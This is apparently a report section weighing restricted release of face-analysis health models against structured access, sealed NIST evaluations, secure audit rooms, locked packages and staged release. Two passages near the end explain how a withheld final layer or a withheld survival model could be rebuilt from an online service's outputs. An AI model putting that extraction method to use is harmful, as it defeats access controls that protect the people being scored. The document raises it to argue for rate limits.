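The same vetting prevents more harm when misusers have no close substitute for the restricted model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 potential misusers, that the restriction cuts each one's chance of getting the weights from 0.9 to 0.2, and that each would do 10 units of harm with the model. If the best substitute lets each misuser do 8 units of harm, the restriction prevents 20 × 0.7 × 2 = 28 units. If it lets each do only 2, the restriction prevents 20 × 0.7 × 8 = 112 units, four times as much.

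A restriction on a model like FAHR-FaceSurvival therefore probably does much more good than one on an ordinary age estimator. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise considers the added risk minimal when a model only provides what people can already get cheaply. It also notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such alternatives. The developer of a face model could do this fairly easily by running the free models on the same test photographs before deciding about release.

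Leaks reduce the benefit of restriction. If the chance of a leak is 40%, roughly the figure for 50 laboratories above, and a leaked file is as easy to get as an open one, then *p*_restricted rises from 0.2 to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, and the harm prevented falls from 112 units to about 67.

The comparison with substitutes can also lead a whole field to underestimate the harm its releases add up to. If four successive models each let a misuser do 2 units more harm than the one before, every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but together they raise the harm per misuser from 2 units to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this accumulation. The problem applies to face models because each new open backbone makes the next substitute easier to build.

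### Does friction stop casual misusers?

Defenders of restriction can argue that most misusers are not determined, even if a determined insurer will get the capability anyway. A man curious about his neighbour's health might click on a download link, but he will not invent a research project or search torrent sites.

In the formula, the harm prevented depends heavily on whether the misusers who are kept out would use a substitute. Suppose that 15 of the 20 misusers are casual and five are determined. The restriction cuts the casual group's chance of getting the weights from 0.9 to 0.05 and the determined group's from 0.9 to 0.65, so the average is still 0.2. If the casual misusers would not use a substitute, but the determined ones would use one that allows 8 units of harm, the restriction prevents 127.5 units of harm from the first group and 2.5 from the second. If the casual misusers would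 also use that substitute, the total drops from 130 units to 28.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how casual misusers behave. The DukeMTMC case gives the argument some indirect support. Nearly all the researchers who kept using the pictures took them from convenient derived versions, which suggests that people use what is easiest to get. But those researchers had an easy alternative, so the case is weak evidence of how people without one would behave.

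The LLaMA leak suggests that restrictions may stop responsible researchers rather than misusers. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca on LLaMA but withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. People with bad intentions could use the leaked file. The article concludes that openness does more good overall. That may be right for a language model with thousands of legitimate uses, but it is less convincing for a model whose main use outside a hospital would be to score people without their consent.

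A restriction also hinders misusers less when the substitutes are easy to use, and they are becoming easier. Wu and colleagues' toolkit needs no programming, and Al Dajani and colleagues offer a public web demonstration of their time-to-death model. Someone who tried the demonstration on a neighbour out of curiosity would probably not know that its forecasts are unreliable for people unlike those in the model's training data.

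## Can results be checked without handing over the weights?

Outsiders can check many claims about a face model without getting a copy of it, as long as somebody lets them run it. What they can learn depends on whether they see only the model's outputs or also its internal workings, and on whose photographs they can use. Most of these arrangements also reduce the risk of a leak, because fewer laboratories hold a copy of the model.

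### Structured access and graded release

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argues that developers should consider how people can use a model as well as which files to publish. A weights file is both information that people can copy and study and a tool that they can use without seeing the file. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the file. The developer needs to control who may run the model and for what purpose. It also needs to control modification and reproduction, so that users can't escape the limits on use by altering the model or building a copy.

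Shevlane mainly argues that publishing only some of the information about a tool rarely prevents bad uses while allowing good ones. People either know too little to use the tool or know enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online.

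In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman treats this kind of access as the middle of a scale on which more openness makes misuse harder to control and more secrecy concentrates power in the developer. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds that whether people can use an available model also depends on what the paper calls resourcing, usability and utility. A clinic where nobody can program would get little use from a free download of FaceAge, but a website might serve it well.

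Two works propose policies based on this scale. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would keep open release for most systems. For the riskiest systems that are still useful to science, it proposes downloads for credentialed researchers and environments where others can use a model without getting its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts users by purpose, from learning to frontier research, and has regulators rather than developers run the tiers. Both were written for much more general AI systems, but a hospital with a face-analysis model has the same choices.

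### An online service

Face2Gene, an online application for healthcare professionals, shows what outsiders can check when they see only a model's answers. A doctor uploads a photograph of a patient who may have a rare genetic syndrome, and its model, DeepGestalt, returns a ranked list of possible syndromes. Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018) explain in *DeepGestalt* that the model finds 130 landmarks on the face, cuts the picture into regions, runs a separate network on each region and averages the results.

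The researchers tested the model on 502 photographs of diagnosed patients. The correct syndrome was among the first ten suggestions for 91% of the photographs and in first place for 60%. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses at random, the first ten suggestions still included the assigned diagnosis 17.8% of the time, which is the fair baseline for the 91% figure.

A clinic could check the 91% figure by uploading 100 of its own diagnosed patients. If the model worked equally well there, about 91 of the lists should include the right syndrome, with a standard error of

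100 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 100) ≈ 2.9

A result of 80 would be strong evidence that the model does worse at that clinic, but it would not show why. The clinic's patients might have syndromes that are harder to recognise.

The clinic couldn't rerun the original test, because most of the patients' photographs are private. It might also be testing a different model, since FDNA, the company behind Face2Gene, periodically retrains DeepGestalt as its collection grows. That collection comes from Face2Gene's users, so a patient's photograph uploaded this year could be used for training next year, which would make a second test on the same patients too easy. Users can detect a changed model by resending a few old photographs and comparing the answers, but a developer who wants outsiders to check a paper should keep the published version running.

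### An evaluator with sealed images

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, tests companies' face software on photographs that the companies never see. Under its instructions for one of these tests, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, the developer signs an agreement and adapts its software to a standard interface. The developer then runs a validation package and sends NIST an encrypted copy of the software. The package lets NIST confirm that the software gives the same output on both sides' computers. NIST then runs the software on its own photographs and publishes the results.

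The developer can't tune its model to photographs it has never seen, and the people in them don't have their pictures sent to dozens of companies. The developer does have to hand over its software, but only to one government laboratory.

NIST tests face recognition at a scale no university could match. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a 2018 test of how well programs find a face in a large collection, which used 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. By August 2026, the accuracy gaps between companies on this task were narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*). On the simpler task of comparing two photographs, accuracy still differed between demographic groups (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

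NIST's tests of age estimation are closer to what FAHR-FaceAge needs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) used about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On the visa photographs NIST also used in 2014, the best program's average error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1.

NIST also measured how often programs judge a 17-year-old to be at least 25, a mistake that matters to shops selling alcohol. In results NIST later added to its report, one program from Innovatrics made this mistake for 20% of girls born in East Africa and practically no boys born in Eastern Europe, a difference that an average error over everybody would have hidden.

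Newer programs do better. In May 2026 the lowest overall rate for this kind of mistake was 1.7%, and the gaps between groups were shrinking, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But no single program is best, because the ranking depends on which ages matter most, the people tested, the image resolution and the chosen threshold, as Singal (2026) explains in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*.

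The process can take less than a week. Innovatrics submitted another program on 6 May 2026, and NIST (2026) had a page of results for it by 12 May. The page breaks down the errors by age, sex and region of birth, and gives the share of photographs the program could not process.

NIST can measure a fault without being able to explain it. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the first six programs on self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost daily since 2000. All six overestimated his age, typically by around five years. The researchers do not know why and suggest that the developers investigate. Even the steadiest program's errors had a standard deviation of about two years, although Kalina held the camera much the same way each day. This is another reason to doubt that the FaceAge website can detect the effect of a bad night's sleep.

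Mass General Brigham could submit FAHR-FaceAge to NIST's test, which is free and open to developers worldwide. Hanaoka (2025) listed 16 developers in *FATE*, including two Czech universities. The results would show how accurately the model estimates age in different groups, but not whether people who look old die sooner, because the records with NIST's photographs cover only age, sex and country of birth. To test FAHR-FaceSurvival in this way, a cancer registry or a group of hospitals would have to run the test.

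### A secure room or a locked model

Developers can also let outsiders inspect a model without letting them copy the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Auditors can work in a secure room on the developer's premises, or they can log in remotely and run whatever analysis they like.

A third option gives auditors no direct access to the real model. The developer gives them a mock model and mock data to write their tests on, then runs those tests on the real model and data. For FAHR-FaceSurvival, the mock model could be the same network with random weights, and the mock data could be public face images.

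Someone has to review what the visitors take out. A table of error rates is harmless and a copy of the weights file is easy to spot, but some internal measurements of a network would let a clever visitor calculate the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a way to settle disputes when a developer objects to an auditor's request.

Visitors to a secure room in Boston could reproduce the published survival finding if the hospital, with its ethics board's agreement, also put the patients' photographs and survival records there. Nobody can do that with the weights alone, even if they are fully open. Visitors could confirm that they had the published model by checking its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The Google models that Azizi and colleagues shared through PhysioNet come with such fingerprints.

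The room would be less convenient for the laboratory in Lyon, which wants to test the model on its own patients and would have to send their photographs to Boston. That transfer would need its own legal justification under the GDPR.

The alternative is to send the model to Lyon in a locked package. The hospital runs it on its own computers and reports only the totals, so no photograph leaves the hospital. The package can include the cropping code and the Boston minimum and maximum needed to scale the survival score, so the hospital can't get these steps wrong by accident. Unlike restricted release, this is meant to let the hospital run the model without being able to open or change it.

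Shevlane describes several ways to lock such a package. The developer can encrypt the weights so that they work only with a secret key stored in protected hardware, or use a licence key that expires. Other methods make a model fail if someone tries to fine-tune it. A skilled attacker may still get the weights out. The developer also can't see whose photographs the hospital uses, so a dishonest employee could score job applicants until the key expired. Shevlane therefore prefers to keep models on the developer's servers where possible. Patient data may well call for a different choice, since a leaked photograph can do as much harm as a leaked model.

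### Releasing one part

Azizi and colleagues built their medical models in three steps. They trained a network on ordinary photographs, trained it further on unlabelled medical images, and then fine-tuned it for particular diagnoses. They released only the networks from the second step. In their tests, this approach cut the data needed from a new hospital by a factor of 3 to 100.

The Boston group's 2025 promise followed a similar plan and left out the survival model's weights. Outsiders can use the FAHR-Face backbone to check whether the pre-training helps and to build their own survival models, but they can't check any score that FAHR-FaceSurvival has produced. The backbone also reduces the data needed to build a model, which helps people with bad intentions too.

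Partial release protects the missing part only if it is hard to rebuild. A developer might publish FaceAge's network without its last layer, but let anyone get age estimates from a website. The missing layer consists of 128 weights and one constant. An outsider could compute the embeddings of 129 faces, get their estimated ages from the website, and solve 129 equations for the 129 unknown numbers. If the website rounded its estimates, the outsider would need more faces, but probably not many more.

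This exact calculation would not work on FAHR-FaceSurvival, because its developers altered the backbone during fine-tuning. But someone could fine-tune the public backbone to imitate the scores from an online service, though it is unclear how good the copy would be. 400 labelled samples were enough to fine-tune MedicalFaceFound, so a developer who publishes a backbone should limit how many scores each user can get from the sensitive model.

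### Releasing in stages

The best-known example of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in four sizes. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the largest to write convincing fake news. It then released the larger versions one at a time, ending with the largest that November.

Staged release gives a developer time to look for misuse before the next step, though it can't undo the previous one. Shevlane considers model size a very imprecise control, because the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at everything, not only at generating fake news, and therefore classes the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure of information rather than structured access.

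Staged release suits a face model even less well. If the Boston group released a smaller survival model first, outsiders would be testing a model the paper does not describe. The waiting period would also reveal little. Fake news has to reach readers to do harm, so researchers can look for it, but an insurer can score photographs for years without anyone outside the company noticing. It would make more sense to widen access to the full model, first to an independent evaluator and then to hospitals that want to test it on their own patients.

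### What an auditor can't learn from answers alone

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send in questions and read the answers, which they call black-box access, can't examine a system rigorously. One reason is that a limited number of tests can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. If a model handles 1,000 randomly chosen photographs without a serious error, its true error rate could still be about 0.3%, since

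(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Even that limit applies only to photographs like the ones tested, not to those taken with a type of camera or showing a skin condition that the test did not include.

Black-box access would block several checks of a face model:

- Heat maps such as Grad-CAM need the network's internal calculations.
- To find out whether FAHR-FaceSurvival could be using the type of camera as a shortcut, an auditor would train a small classifier to guess the camera from the embeddings. If no classifier could do it, the model would be unlikely to depend on the camera.
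- Hidden abilities may appear only after further training. Marshalkin's test of whether an age estimator could learn to match faces required access to the network's features.
- An auditor who wants the smallest change to a photograph that turns a low-risk score into a high-risk one can find it much more efficiently with the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the score.

Some checks require more than the weights. For example, an auditor would need the training records to learn whether photographs of the same patient were in both the training and test sets. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box" and consider it just as necessary as access to the weights.

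*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access shows how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two positions are similar in that, under both, some audits need deeper access.

The most pressing disputes about the Boston models can be tested using only the models' outputs. An auditor could measure how much a smile changes the survival score, or check whether the age gap predicts survival among Black patients. Deeper access, such as to the weights, becomes important when someone has to explain a problem that such a test has found, or wants to know what else the model could learn to do.

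### Who pays and who chooses the examiner

Computing power is a minor cost. At the speed of FAHR-Face's published code, scoring 2,700 patients would take less than four hours on an ordinary processor. Staff cost more, because somebody has to approve users, review results and keep old versions working for years after the grant ends. Shevlane acknowledges that this may be too much for many academic laboratories and proposes a shared platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide on access.

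Developers pay nothing for NIST's age tests. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security support the work, and they and other US agencies supplied the photographs. These agencies have practical reasons to want good face software. It is less obvious who would pay for an equivalent test of survival models, though a research funder or medical regulator would be a natural candidate.

The bigger weakness is that the owner usually decides who may examine the model. FDNA offers Face2Gene to healthcare professionals, which excludes most computer scientists and journalists. Developers submit their software to NIST voluntarily, so a company that expects a bad result can decline to submit. Mass General Brigham could likewise invite sympathetic visitors to a secure room and turn away critics.

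Shevlane suggests that governments could require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access, or that independent bodies could set the standard. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where the law limits conflicts of interest, and want the auditors' level of access disclosed in every audit. Journals could act sooner by asking for an independent test before they publish a paper on a model whose weights will stay private. Without such a rule, a favourable audit may reflect only the developer's choice of auditor.

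The table assumes that the developer cooperates and keeps the published version available.

| Alternative | Rerunning the published test | Testing new patients | Finding bias | Adapting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Only on public photographs | Yes, if the hospital may upload them | Shows differences between groups, but rarely the cause | No, unless the service offers fine-tuning |
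| Evaluator with sealed images | Only if the developer shares its test photographs with the evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator has photographs and survival records | Shows differences reliably if the samples are large, but rarely the cause | No |
| Secure environment | Yes, even on private photographs if the hospital allows it | Yes, if the photographs may travel | Yes, and can help find the cause | Possible inside, but the adapted model stays there |
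| Locked model sent to a hospital | Only on public photographs | Yes, and the photographs stay at the hospital | Shows differences among that hospital's patients | No, unless someone breaks the lock |
| Backbone only | No | Only with a new model built on the backbone | In the backbone, but not in the withheld model's scores | Yes, for good or bad purposes |
| Staged release | Only for the versions released so far | Only for the versions released so far | Yes, but an early version may have different faults | Yes, and the developer can't reverse it |
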